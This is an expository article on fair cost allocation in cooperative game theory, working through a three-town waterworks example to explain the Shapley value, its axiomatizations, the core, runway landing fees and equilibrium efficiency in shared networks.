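# Dividing shared costs fairly: the Shapley value, its alternatives and what they cost in efficiency

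## What it means to divide a shared cost

Cost sharing, or cost allocation, is the problem of dividing the cost of a joint facility, such as a reservoir, a set of bicycle trails or a computer network, among its users. One shared facility usually costs less than a separate one for each user, but the engineering plans do not determine who should get the saving. Much of the theory comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can gain by acting together. Jain and Mahdian (2011), in *Cost Sharing*, describe a central question of that field as how to divide the benefits or costs of a joint effort, given what individuals and groups want and what seems fair.

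Charging each user of a shared facility only for the extra cost it causes can leave much of the bill unpaid. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1980) explain why in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*. Large facilities, such as reservoirs, cost less per user than small ones, so the extra costs of the individual users may add up to much less than the total. No single user caused the remainder. Some earlier writers concluded that there is no economically justifiable way to divide it, but Young and colleagues observe that somebody usually has to pay it anyway. *Sharing Costs Fairly* (1981), a lay summary of the same research from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, says that no correct answer exists and looks for a reasonable one instead.

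### A waterworks for three towns

Suppose that towns A, B and C each need a fixed amount of water. Each could build its own plant, two could share a plant while the third builds its own, or all three could share one waterworks. The costs, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| Towns served | Cost | Cost if each builds alone | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
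| C | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A and B | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| A and C | 13 | 16 | 3 |
| B and C | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 16 | 24 | 8 |

The second column gives the *cost function* c(S), where S is any group of towns. Game theorists call any such group a *coalition*, even if it has one member or includes every town. A coalition's *stand-alone cost* is what it would pay for service without the other towns, so c(A) = 6 for A alone and c(AB) = 10 for A and B together.

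Young and colleagues define c(S) as the cost of the cheapest way to serve S, whether by one plant or several. If A and C were too far apart to share a plant, c(AC) would be 16, the price of two plants. Under this definition, two separate groups never raise their total cost by merging, because they can always keep their existing arrangements (the cost function is *subadditive*). The cost of serving S must also not depend on what anyone outside S does. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, points out that the standard model assumes this implicitly. The assumption would fail if, say, C's wells lowered the water table under A.

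Filling in the table can be a lot of work, because n participants have 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions to cost. Three towns have 7, but the 18 Swedish municipalities that Young and colleagues studied have 262,143. The researchers merged the municipalities into six groups, which left 63 coalitions.

The *marginal cost* of a town is the rise in total cost when it joins a given group. It depends on the group:

| Newcomer | Joins nobody | Joins one other town | Joins both other towns |
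| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 2 (with B), 3 (with C) | 2 |
| B | 8 | 4 (with A), 4 (with C) | 3 |
| C | 10 | 7 (with A), 6 (with B) | 6 |

If A builds first, B joins next and C comes last, their marginal costs are 6, 4 and 6. In the opposite order, C's marginal cost is 10, B's is 4 and A's is 2. Both sets add up to the total cost of 16, but A's share is three times as large in the first order as in the second. We cannot tell from the finished waterworks which order is the right one, or whether there was an order at all.

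No number in the marginal-cost table rises as one reads along a row. That makes the cost function *submodular*: a newcomer never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it. In symbols, if S is contained in T and town i is in neither, then

c(S with i) − c(S) ≥ c(T with i) − c(T).

*Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs* (Moulin and Shenker, 1996) uses an equivalent definition of submodularity, in which the costs of any two coalitions add up to at least the cost of their union plus the cost of their overlap. AB and BC cost 10 + 14 = 24, and their union and overlap cost 16 + 8 = 24, so the condition holds with equality. If the joint waterworks had cost 17, A would have added 3 to the cost for B and C but only 2 to the cost for B alone. The cost function would then no longer have been submodular, although building together would still have been by far the cheapest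 plan.

Submodularity matters because many of the reassuring theorems about cost sharing assume it. Lloyd Shapley's *Cores of Convex Games* (1971) studies games in which the incentive to join a coalition grows with the coalition, and savings behave this way when costs are submodular. A natural case is a fixed tree of pipes, which Moulin and Shenker use as their main example. A newcomer adds only the pipes that nobody in the group already needs, and a larger group leaves fewer of those to add.

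But this assumption doesn't always hold. Roughgarden and Sundararajan note in *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* (2009) that costs are generally not submodular if the planner can choose the cheapest set of network links for each coalition. Young and colleagues thought it "perhaps more typical" for the savings from each extra participant to grow at first and then shrink, and they found a fair division much harder to justify in that case.

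A division has *budget balance* when the charges add up exactly to the cost, here 16. Charging every town its stand-alone cost would raise 24. Charging every town the marginal cost of joining last would raise 2 + 3 + 6 = 11, leaving the kind of shortfall Young and colleagues had in mind. Infinitely many divisions between these two add up to 16.

### Who decides what

In the simplest setting, a fixed group splits a known bill. The three towns have agreed to build, everyone knows how much water each will take, and only the charges remain to be decided. Young and colleagues argue that game theory suits such decisions well because the planner needs only an estimate of each user's demand at one target level, not a whole demand curve. They acknowledge that even these estimates are often unreliable, and that the method requires the right project size to be known already.

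Often, though, users also choose how much to take or which route to use, and then the rule for dividing the cost affects the cost itself. Suppose the towns split the running costs equally, however much water each one draws. A town that draws another three dollars' worth of water adds one dollar to its own bill and two dollars to its neighbours' bills, so it has little reason to economize. In computer networks, users usually choose their routes, and the designer sets a *cost-sharing protocol*, a rule fixed in advance that divides the cost of each network link among those who use it.

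A third kind of problem arises when a provider must decide whom to serve without knowing what the service is worth to each user. Suppose water from the joint works is worth 5 to A, 7 to B and 5 to C. Serving A and B is worth 12 and costs 10, a surplus of 2. Serving all three is worth 17 and costs 16, a surplus of only 1, because C adds 6 to the cost and gains 5. Every other group of towns would cost more to serve than the service is worth to it. A provider who knew these values would leave C out. In practice the provider has to ask, and if a town's charge depends on its answer, the town may gain by misstating the value. Moulin and Shenker therefore study procedures that ask users what they are willing to pay, then determine whom to serve and what to charge them. A *truthful mechanism* is such a procedure in which stating one's real willingness to pay is always a best choice. Economists also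 call it strategyproof or incentive-compatible.

### Two users and two links

When users choose for themselves, the natural prediction is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no user gains by changing only their own choice. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, gives an example in which k users all want to get from the same starting point to the same destination. They can use either of two parallel links, one costing 1 and the other costing k, and the users of a link share its cost equally. With two users, the links cost 1 and 2.

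| Choices | First user pays | Second user pays | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both take the cheap link | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| First cheap, second dear | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| First dear, second cheap | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both take the dear link | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both users choosing the cheap link is an equilibrium, since either would pay 2 instead of 0.50 by leaving. The split outcomes are not equilibria, because the user alone on the expensive link would cut its payment from 2 to 0.50 by switching. Both users choosing the expensive link is also an equilibrium, at twice the necessary cost. Each pays 1 there, and a user who moved alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, the whole cost of that link. This equilibrium doesn't depend on the tie. If the expensive link cost 1.90, each user would pay 0.95 there and 1 after moving alone.

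Two ratios compare the cost of a Nash equilibrium with the lowest possible cost. The *price of anarchy* uses the worst equilibrium, which here gives 2/1 = 2, and the *price of stability* uses the best, which gives 1/1 = 1. The worst-case ratio comes from *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), whose conference version appeared a decade earlier and used the name "coordination ratio". The paper was motivated by internet traffic, where each extra user on a link slows everyone down. When users share the cost of a link, each extra user makes it cheaper for the others, and the risk is that everyone stays on a link that is more expensive than necessary.

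Which ratio is more informative depends on how much guidance the users get. Anshelevich and colleagues favour the price of stability for networks in which a protocol can propose a set of routes and each user then accepts or defects. A designer who can propose routes can aim for the best equilibrium. Where nobody can coordinate the users, the price of anarchy is the safer measure. The University of Bonn's lecture notes *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2020) prove that the price of stability is always 1 when all users have the same options, because nobody gains by leaving if everybody is on the cheapest option. When users have different destinations, even the best equilibrium can cost more than the cheapest network.

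### Two meanings of "efficiency"

The literature uses "efficiency" for two different things. In Shapley's theory of fair division, the efficiency axiom requires only that the payoffs add up to the total available. Serrano concedes of this axiom that "the name of the first axiom should be different", and *The Shapley value*, a set of lecture notes from Université Paris-Dauphine, calls the same property budget balance. Karlin and Giotis (2005), in *Introduction to Cost Sharing*, list efficiency and budget balance as separate goals. They use "efficiency" to mean serving the set of users for whom total value minus cost is highest.

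An outcome is *socially efficient* if it has the lowest possible total cost, or the highest possible total value minus cost. In cost sharing, "efficiency" can also mean that the shares add up to the total cost. Confusing the two does little harm when a fixed group splits a known bill. If everyone needs the service and one joint facility is the cheapest way to provide it, building that facility is already socially efficient, and the shares only have to add up to its cost.

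Once people make choices, an outcome can have budget balance without social efficiency, or the reverse. When both users use the expensive link, their payments cover its cost exactly, but the network costs twice what it should. Similarly, charging town A 5, B 7 and C 4 covers the bill of 16, and all three could agree to this because no town pays more than the water is worth to it. But it wastes half of the possible surplus, because serving C costs more than C gains. Serving only A and B is socially efficient, but charging them 3 and 5 leaves 2 of the 10 unpaid.

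Whether that gap is tolerable depends on whether outside money can cover it. In Moulin and Shenker's example, a neighbourhood wants to build its own bicycle trails. It can run a deficit if it can draw on the wider community's budget; otherwise the residents' charges have to cover the cost. Moulin and Shenker also cite a 1976 theorem by Green, Kohlberg and Laffont that, in general, no truthful mechanism can guarantee both budget balance and social efficiency.

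### Four views of a good rule

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about what makes a division right. One view is that each participant should pay its marginal cost averaged over all the orders in which the participants could arrive, which is the *Shapley value*. Another is that no coalition should pay more than its stand-alone cost. The budget-balanced charges that meet this condition form the *core*. The *nucleolus* is the single division that makes the saving of the worst-treated coalition as large as possible, then that of the next worst, and so on. A third view, the closest to everyday practice, is that shares should be equal or proportional to something measurable, such as population or water use. A fourth is that charges should be judged by the choices they lead people to make, such as how much water to draw, which link to use or whether to join at all.

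## The case for charging average marginal cost

A town's marginal cost depends on when it joins the project, and the finished waterworks doesn't show which order is right. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed charging each participant its average marginal cost over all possible orders. For three towns, there are six orders to average.

| Order of arrival | A pays | B pays | C pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
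| A, B, C | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Average | 3.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

Every row adds up to 16, so the averages do too. B pays 3 less than it would alone, and A and C each pay 2.5 less.

Listing the orders soon becomes impractical, since ten participants have 3,628,800 of them. But a newcomer's marginal cost depends only on who is already there, so we can group the orders by coalition. With n participants in all and s of them in coalition S, participant i pays the sum, over every coalition S that contains i, of

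[(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [c(S) − c(S without i)].

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which i arrives just after the other members of S and before everyone else. With three towns, this fraction is 1/3 for arriving first, 1/6 for arriving second behind a particular town and 1/3 for arriving last. A therefore pays 6/3 + 2/6 + 3/6 + 2/3 = 3.5.

Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, offers an intuitive story for the average. The participants sign up in a random order, and each pays the cost it adds when it joins. Instead of holding the lottery, they agree that each will pay the amount it would expect to pay on average. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described his value in similar terms, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Towns that think it fair to draw lots for places in a queue, and that don't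 mind risk, have a reason to accept the result. But the story assumes that a newcomer should pay the full cost it adds, which a town could reasonably dispute, though Shapley's main argument does not rely on the queue.

### Four axioms and one rule

Shapley wrote down properties that a rule should have and proved that only one rule has them all. In the usual modern form there are four:

- *Budget balance*: the charges add up to the cost of serving everyone.
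- *Symmetry*: two participants pay the same if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- *Null player*: a participant that adds nothing to the cost of any coalition pays nothing.
- *Additivity*: if one cost function is the sum of two others, each participant's charge is the sum of its charges under those two.

Shapley himself listed three axioms, because he combined budget balance and the null player property into one. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics reproduces his list in its entry *Shapley value*.

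The proof uses simple cost functions, which Young calls primitive. For a given group R, a coalition costs 1 if it contains all of R and 0 otherwise. An interpreter's fee has this form if a meeting needs the interpreter only when both the French and Japanese delegates attend.

Every cost function is a sum of multiples of these blocks. The multiples for the single towns A, B and C are their own costs, 6, 8 and 10. A and B together cost 10 rather than 14, so the multiple for AB is −4. Similarly, the multiples for AC and BC are −3 and −4. For all three towns, these six blocks add up to 24 − 11 = 13. The true cost is 16, so the multiple for ABC is 3.

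| Block | Amount | A's part | B's part | C's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| AB | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| AC | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| BC | −4 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| ABC | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 16 | 3.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

The axioms determine every charge for a single block. Anyone outside the group adds no cost to any coalition and so pays nothing. The members are interchangeable, so they pay equal amounts, and budget balance sets those amounts. Additivity then requires the charges for the whole cost function to be the sums of the charges for the blocks, so at most one rule can satisfy all four axioms. Average marginal cost does satisfy them, because marginal costs add up to the total in every order, a null player's marginal costs are always zero, interchangeable participants have the same average, and the marginal costs of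 a sum of cost functions are the sums of their marginal costs.

The proof needs all four axioms. Without the null player axiom, the towns could split the bill equally. Without symmetry, they could always be charged their marginal costs in the order A, B, C. Without budget balance, each town could pay its stand-alone cost, and without additivity, the towns could divide the bill in proportion to those costs.

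One might object that some of these blocks are not believable cost functions. No pair of towns costs minus 4 to serve, so it shouldn't matter how a rule would divide such a cost. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that to fix the value for one cost function, the axioms need to hold only for that function's subgames, which ignore some of the participants, and for the cost functions one can build by adding and subtracting those subgames. These still include the negative blocks, but not every other cost function one could invent.

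### Is additivity about fairness?

People have found additivity the hardest axiom to accept. A town that adds nothing to the cost can fairly complain about being billed, and so can a town that pays more than an identical one. It is harder to say who is treated unfairly when additivity fails. Young himself introduces it as a convenience for accountants. Firms sort costs into categories such as operations, maintenance and interest, and want to divide each category separately without the choice of categories affecting anyone's total.

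A rule that lacks this property can let the bookkeeper change what each town pays by splitting the bill differently. Suppose the towns divide costs in proportion to their stand-alone costs. If they apply the rule to the whole bill of $16 million, they pay 4, 5.33 and 6.67 million. Now suppose that 8 million of the bill is for local pipes that each town needs whether or not it cooperates: 2 million for A, 2 million for B and 4 million for C. The towns bill the pipes directly and apply the rule only to the other 8 million. Without pipes, their stand-alone costs are 4, 6 and 6 million, so they pay 2, 3 and 3 million for the shared part and 4, 5 and 7 million altogether. C pays a third of a million dollars more because the bill was split, although no cost has changed. Under the Shapley value, the towns pay 3.5, 5 and 7.5 million either way.

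However, this example requires only that costs which belong to one town and never interact with the others should not affect how the rest is divided. This is much weaker than additivity. Young lists a property of this kind separately, as part of what he calls covariance, and the nucleolus also satisfies it. Full additivity extends the requirement to cost categories in which the towns do save by cooperating, where the fairness argument is weaker.

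Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, suggests a different defence of additivity, which replaces the sum of two games with their average. Say the towns must agree on charges before a test drill shows whether the ground is rock or clay, and both are equally likely. They could divide the expected cost now, or agree to apply the rule once they know the result. Additivity makes each town's expected payment the same under both plans. This is a good argument if the value is a forecast of what a participant can expect, as Hart sees it. It is less clear why additivity should bind towns that already know their costs.

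### Young's theorem

A better reply to the objection is to derive the Shapley value without the axiom. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) does this by requiring that a participant's charge not fall when each of its marginal costs rises or stays the same. The Shapley value is the only symmetric, budget-balanced rule that meets this condition. The published version, *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young, 1985), recommends the value for problems such as cost allocation, where the underlying figures keep changing.

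The motivating case in *Cost Allocation* is a firm that divides overheads among its divisions. One manager makes a division cheaper to include in every possible combination, while other managers raise or lower their own costs. Young's condition ensures that the first manager's charge does not go up as a result, so that manager is not punished for good work.

The proof uses only one consequence of the condition, often called *marginality*: a participant whose marginal costs are the same under two cost functions pays the same under both. In the waterworks example, A belongs to four of the seven blocks (A, AB, AC and ABC). Deleting the other three changes none of A's marginal costs, so A's charge cannot change either, and we can find it from a cost function with only four blocks.

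The general argument builds up from the simplest case. If nothing costs anything, symmetry and budget balance make every charge zero. By marginality, a null player must then pay zero under any cost function, because its marginal costs are the same as when nothing costs anything. So if a cost function has a single block, the block's members split its cost equally and everyone else pays zero. With more blocks, anyone missing from at least one block pays the same as under the simpler cost function without that block, as A did. Participants who belong to every block are interchangeable, so they divide what remains equally. The argument doesn't require charges to add up across cost functions. Young's 1982 version uses only games where merging two groups never hurts, so his result doesn't rely on absurd examples.

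This responds to the objection by showing that one can derive the Shapley value without assuming additivity. Young points out that marginality is much weaker than the null player and additivity axioms combined, and seems only slightly stronger than the null player axiom alone. Hart calls it surprising that additivity follows from marginality, symmetry and budget balance.

But the argument then rests on marginality, which is not a neutral premise. Suppose B discovers a cheaper spring, which cuts the cost of every coalition containing B by 3. The marginal costs of A and C don't change, so their charges can't either, and B keeps all 3. This seems right if B paid for the search. But if the towns see themselves as partners who share good and bad luck, they might prefer to split the gain, as equal division would. Marginality rules that out. It amounts to the view that participants should answer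 only for their own effects on cost. People can disagree with this view, but at least the disagreement is about fairness rather than accounting. Full marginality also isn't indispensable, since Basteck and Huettner (2023) improve on Young's theorem with a condition that requires less independence from other participants' circumstances.

### Equal effects on each other, and the potential

Roger Myerson derived the Shapley value another way in 1980. His condition, *balanced contributions*, applies to every pair of participants. For example, A's presence must save C exactly as much as C's presence saves A.

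This condition and budget balance are enough to determine the charges. If only two towns take part, they must split their saving equally, so A and B would pay 4 and 6, A and C would pay 4.5 and 8.5, and B and C would pay 6 and 8. When all three take part, A and C must save each other the same amount. A would pay 4 without C, and C would pay 8 without A, so C must pay 4 more than A. By the same reasoning, B must pay 1.5 more than A. The charges add up to 16 only if A pays 3.5, B pays 5 and C pays 7.5. These charges meet the condition for every pair, since A and C save each other 0.5, A and B save each other 1, and B and C also save each other 1.

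Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, start from the shortfall that arises when each town pays only the marginal cost of joining last. They show that exactly one set of numbers, apart from an arbitrary starting point, can replace the coalitions' costs so that the last-place marginal amounts cover the bill. The resulting charges are the Shapley value, and the number for each coalition is called its *potential*. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, explains how to calculate it. The potential of the empty coalition is 0. The potential of any other coalition is the sum of its cost and the potentials of all the coalitions formed by removing one member, divided by its number of members.

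| Coalition | Calculation | Potential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 / 1 | 6 |
| B | 8 / 1 | 8 |
| C | 10 / 1 | 10 |
| A and B | (10 + 6 + 8) / 2 | 12 |
| A and C | (13 + 6 + 10) / 2 | 14.5 |
| B and C | (14 + 8 + 10) / 2 | 16 |
| A, B and C | (16 + 12 + 14.5 + 16) / 3 | 19.5 |

A pays 19.5 − 16 = 3.5, B pays 19.5 − 14.5 = 5 and C pays 19.5 − 12 = 7.5. This construction doesn't require the symmetry, null player or additivity axioms, and it uses only the given cost function and its subgames.

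The potential also led Hart and Mas-Colell to a *consistency* property. Suppose C pays its 7.5 and leaves, and A and B renegotiate how to divide the remaining 8.5. To work out what A would owe without B, they take the cost of serving A and C, which is 13, and subtract C's Shapley charge in that pair, 8.5, which leaves 4.5. The same calculation for B gives 14 − 8 = 6. These add up to 10.5, which is 2 more than the 8.5 they have to cover. A and B split that saving equally and again pay 3.5 and 5. The Shapley value is the only rule that leaves the charges unchanged in every such renegotiation and also splits the saving equally between two participants. This result depends on how the remaining problem is defined. A different definition, which Young discusses, helps to single out the nucleolus instead.

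None of these foundations guarantees that every coalition pays at most its stand-alone cost, but the Shapley value has that property when costs are submodular.

### Runways and network links

In some problems the Shapley value reduces to a rule that is easy to explain. The best-known example is dividing the cost of a runway among the aircraft that land on it. A runway long enough for the largest aircraft also serves all the smaller ones, so the cost of any set of landings is the cost of the runway that its largest aircraft needs. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that a rule others had already proposed for landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value. Under this rule, all landings share equally the cost of the stretch that the smallest aircraft need. All landings except those of the smallest type share the cost of the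 next stretch equally, and so on up to the largest type, which alone pays for the last stretch.

This is because, in any order of arrival, the first landing that needs a given stretch is charged for all of it, and later landings that need it add nothing to its cost. Each of these landings is equally likely to be first, so on average they are charged equal shares. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so we can calculate the shares for each stretch separately and add them.

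Young gives figures for Birmingham airport in 1968–69, when eleven types of aircraft made 13,572 landings. Five types are enough to show the pattern.

| Aircraft | Landings | Annual cost of the runway it needs (£) | Charge per landing (£) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fokker Friendship | 42 | 65,899 | 4.86 |
| Viscount 800 | 9,555 | 76,725 | 5.66 |
| BAC 111 (500) | 1,315 | 98,142 | 11.13 |
| Britannia 300 | 151 | 113,322 | 44.80 |
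| Boeing 707 | 22 | 117,676 | 162.24 |

The Fokker's charge is £65,899 divided by all 13,572 landings. The Boeing's is so high mostly because only 22 landings share the last stretch, which costs £2,236, or about £102 each. A flat fee would have been £8.67 per landing, and the Viscounts would have helped pay for tarmac they didn't use.

*The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees* (1982) shows that this is the only rule that satisfies a set of properties stated just for runway problems. An airport manager who accepts those properties doesn't need an opinion about cost functions in general. But one might want other properties, and *Airport Problems* (2014), a survey of the subject, lists many competing rules.

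A network link works like a single stretch of runway. If a link costs 12 and four users' routes include it, whoever comes first in a random order pays 12 and the others pay nothing, so each user pays 3 on average. Splitting each link's cost equally among its users therefore gives the Shapley value of the network's cost, taking the users' actual routes as given. In the earlier example of two parallel links, two users who are both on the link costing 2 pay 1 each. If c(S) instead stood for the cheapest way to connect each coalition, the total would be 1 and the Shapley value would charge them 0.50 each. Equal link shares thus divide the cost of the existing network fairly, in Shapley's sense, even when that network is wasteful.

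For a link of cost c with k users, the potential is c × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k), or c times the harmonic number H(k). This quantity also helps to bound the cost of equilibria when the users of each link split its cost equally.

### Who counts as one participant

The Birmingham charges treat each landing as a participant. If the eleven aircraft types were the participants instead, each type would pay an eleventh of the cost of the first stretch, about £5,991. The Fokker, with only 42 landings, would pay £143 per landing instead of £4.86, while a Viscount would pay 74 pence. Both calculations use the Shapley value and satisfy all four axioms.

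Young raises the same difficulty with a mathematician who flies from Washington to lecture in New York, Boston and Chicago. The round trip costs $540. Separate return trips to the three cities would cost $120, $180 and $420 respectively, and trips to two cities would cost $180 for New York and Boston, $480 for New York and Chicago, and $510 for Boston and Chicago. If the three sponsors are the participants, the Shapley value charges New York $60, Boston $105 and Chicago $375. The mathematician gives two lectures in New York, three in Boston and one in Chicago. If the six lectures are the participants instead, the cities pay $52, $123 and $365. Young thinks the right choice depends on the context. The axioms don't help with this choice because they apply only after someone has decided who the participants are.

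Sometimes it is clear who the participants are, but they differ in ways that the cost function does not include, such as population. Symmetry rules out using that information. *Weighted Shapley values* drop symmetry and give each participant a positive weight. Members of a block then split it in proportion to their weights instead of equally. If C has weight 2 and the other towns have weight 1, C takes two-thirds of each block it shares with one town and half of the block for all three. The charges become 3.75 for A, 5.42 for B and 6.83 for C. Hart and Mas-Colell show that their consistency property also leads to weighted values if two participants need not split their saving equally.

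A heavier weight lowers C's bill because most of the shared blocks are savings, and C now gets more of them. This version draws the last place in the queue first, with C twice as likely to get it as either of the others, and then fills the earlier places in the same way. If the lottery instead drew the first place with those odds and worked forwards, C would be more likely to arrive early, when its marginal cost is high, and would pay 8.17. On a network link, this second lottery makes users pay in proportion to their weights. Anyone who proposes a weighted value should therefore say which lottery it uses, because a large town could gain from one and lose from the other.

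### Computing the value

The general formula requires the cost of every coalition, so Young and his colleagues had to merge the Swedish municipalities they studied into six groups. The Shapley charges for the groups ranged from 6.61 to 20.01 million crowns, out of a total of 83.82 million. But the formula treated each group as one participant, however many municipalities it contained.

The Shapley value can be much quicker to compute when a game has special structure. At Birmingham, the calculation took eleven divisions for 13,572 participants. In *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks*, Ryzák and Kroupa (2026) get similarly fast formulas for a family of games on networks by writing each game as a fairly short list of the blocks used in Shapley's proof. They also note that the problem is hard even for some games that are easy to describe. In weighted voting,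 where a coalition wins if its members' votes reach a quota, computing the value exactly is as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The same is true when towns share the cost of the cheapest tree of pipes connecting them to a source.

The usual way around this is to draw m orders of arrival at random, work out each participant's marginal cost in each order, and take the averages. The estimates are right on average, and they always add up exactly to the bill because the marginal costs in each sampled order do. The typical error is the standard deviation of a participant's marginal cost divided by the square root of m, so each further digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many orders. For town A, the standard deviation over the six orders is 1.8 million dollars, so 100 random orders give a typical error of 0.18 million dollars, and 10,000 orders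 reduce it to 0.018 million.

Sampling random orders saves computation when there are many participants. Suppose there are 50 towns, and each town's marginal cost varies by at most 4 million dollars between orders. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, implies that about 6,100 random orders are enough to put all 50 estimates within 0.1 million dollars of the true values with a probability of at least 95%. That requires computing at most 305,000 coalition costs, compared with more than a quadrillion for the exact formula.

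If a computer can calculate a coalition's cost in a second, 305,000 of them take three and a half days. If each calculation requires an engineering study, sampling is impractical too. Sampling also works less well when a town's marginal cost is usually small but occasionally enormous, for example because some rare combination of towns requires a second reservoir. A modest sample could easily miss that combination. Two properly drawn samples will also produce slightly different bills, so the towns would have to agree on the random draw before seeing what they would owe.

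## The case that no group should overpay

If the three towns split the cost of the waterworks equally, each pays 5.33 million dollars. A and B together then pay 10.67 million, although a plant for just the two of them would cost 10 million. They have reason to call the split unfair, and they might build without C. The core excludes any division that charges a coalition more than its stand-alone cost.

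Francis Edgeworth described agreements of this kind for markets in 1881, and Donald Gillies brought the idea into game theory in 1959. Water planners had their own version, which Young and colleagues trace to Ransmeier's 1942 study of projects by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency that built dams.

One strategic argument for the core is that, if joining is voluntary, a group that can do better by itself has no reason to stay. Serrano therefore treats the core as a prediction of what happens when people can form any group they like. He cites a bargaining model by Perry and Reny in which anyone can propose a coalition and a division at any moment. If the game and all its subgames have non-empty cores, a class of stable outcomes of the bargaining coincides with the core. The argument is much weaker once the joint plant exists, because the towns have by then given up their alternatives,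 and it doesn't apply if a government orders them to cooperate.

### Overpaying and subsidizing

The other argument is that nobody should have to subsidize anybody else. When a group pays less than it adds to the cost, the others have to cover the difference. C adds 6 million to the cost of serving A and B but pays only 5.33 million under equal shares, so A and B together overpay by 0.67 million.

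The two amounts always match if charges have budget balance. Write p(S) for what coalition S pays in total, N for the whole group and R for everyone outside S. Then p(S) + p(R) = c(N), so

p(S) ≤ c(S) exactly when p(R) ≥ c(N) − c(S).

The right-hand side is what R adds to the cost when it joins S. So if no group pays more than its stand-alone cost, every group pays at least what it adds, and vice versa. Young and colleagues point out that the second condition makes sense as a fairness principle even where cooperation is compulsory. Someone unpersuaded by the argument that groups might leave may still accept the core for this reason.

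Regulators use both conditions to look for cross-subsidies between a company's services. In *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, Faulhaber (2005) looks back on the 1975 article that rigorously defined these tests and complains that people have often misapplied them. Mistakes are easy to make when total charges don't equal total cost, because the charges can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a grant covers 4 million of the waterworks, and A, B and C pay 3, 4 and 5 million. Every coalition pays less than its stand-alone cost, but C pays less than the 6 million it adds. Now suppose a private owner charges them 6, 6 and 8 million and keeps 4 million as profit. Every coalition covers what it adds, but A and B together pay 12 million for what they could have had for 10 million.

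For this reason, the definition in the Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Subsidy-Free Pricing* links the two tests only for a supplier that earns normal profits. *Maximizing US Postal Service Profits from Competitive Products* likewise says the US postal regulator can use either test, with qualifications when the Postal Service does not break even. In some rail disputes, regulators estimate what a hypothetical railroad would cost. The Surface Transportation Board's *2Q Report on Rate Case Review Metrics 2026* lists cases that used this method.

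### The core of the waterworks

For the three towns, the core consists of all charges that satisfy

- p(A) ≤ 6, p(B) ≤ 8 and p(C) ≤ 10
- p(A) + p(B) ≤ 10
- p(A) + p(C) ≤ 13
- p(B) + p(C) ≤ 14
- p(A) + p(B) + p(C) = 16.

If A and B pay at most 10 of the 16 million, C must pay at least 6. Similarly, B must pay at least 3 and A at least 2. The core is therefore every division of 16 million in which A pays between 2 and 6, B between 3 and 8, and C between 6 and 10. The Shapley charges of 3.5, 5 and 7.5 are well within these ranges.

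These limits depend on what each town could do without the others, which may be a matter of luck. A town beside a clean lake has a low stand-alone cost, so the ceiling on its charge is low too. The core in effect treats the lake as the town's own. Someone who thinks the water belongs to the whole region could accept the cost figures and still reject the ceiling.

### When no division passes

Sometimes every possible division overcharges some group. The Bonn lecture notes give an example with three travellers who can only buy tickets that cost 1 euro and cover up to two people. Any pair can travel on one ticket, so no pair should pay more than 1 euro. Adding up the limits for the three pairs counts each traveller's payment twice, so twice the total can be at most 3 euros. The three travellers can therefore pay at most 1.50 euros in total, but they need two tickets, which cost 2 euros.

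The Bondareva–Shapley theorem turns this calculation into a general test. Give each coalition S a weight w(S) between 0 and 1, chosen so that for every participant, the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. Such weights are called *balanced*. Serrano suggests thinking of them as fractions of time. Each traveller could spend half the time in a pair with one of the others and half in a pair with the other, which gives every pair a weight of 1/2. The theorem says that the core is non-empty if and only if, for every set of balanced weights,

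the sum of w(S) × c(S) over all coalitions ≥ c(N).

Serving everyone together must cost no more than any time-sharing arrangement among smaller groups. The travellers fail this condition because half of each pair's ticket adds up to 1.50 euros, which is less than the cost of serving them all together.

The condition is necessary because any charges in the core satisfy p(S) ≤ c(S) for every coalition S. If we multiply each inequality by the weight of S and add the results, each participant's charge counts exactly once in total, so the left side is c(N), which therefore cannot exceed the weighted sum of the coalitions' costs. The converse follows from the duality theorem of linear programming, which implies that the most one can collect without overcharging any coalition equals the smallest such weighted sum.

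For the three towns, the smallest sum is (10 + 13 + 14)/2 = 18.5 million, well above the actual cost of 16 million. If the joint waterworks had cost 19 million, the towns should still have built it together, because the best alternative, one plant for two towns and another for the third, would have cost 20 million. But any division of the 19 million would have overcharged some pair, so the core can be empty even when a project is worth building.

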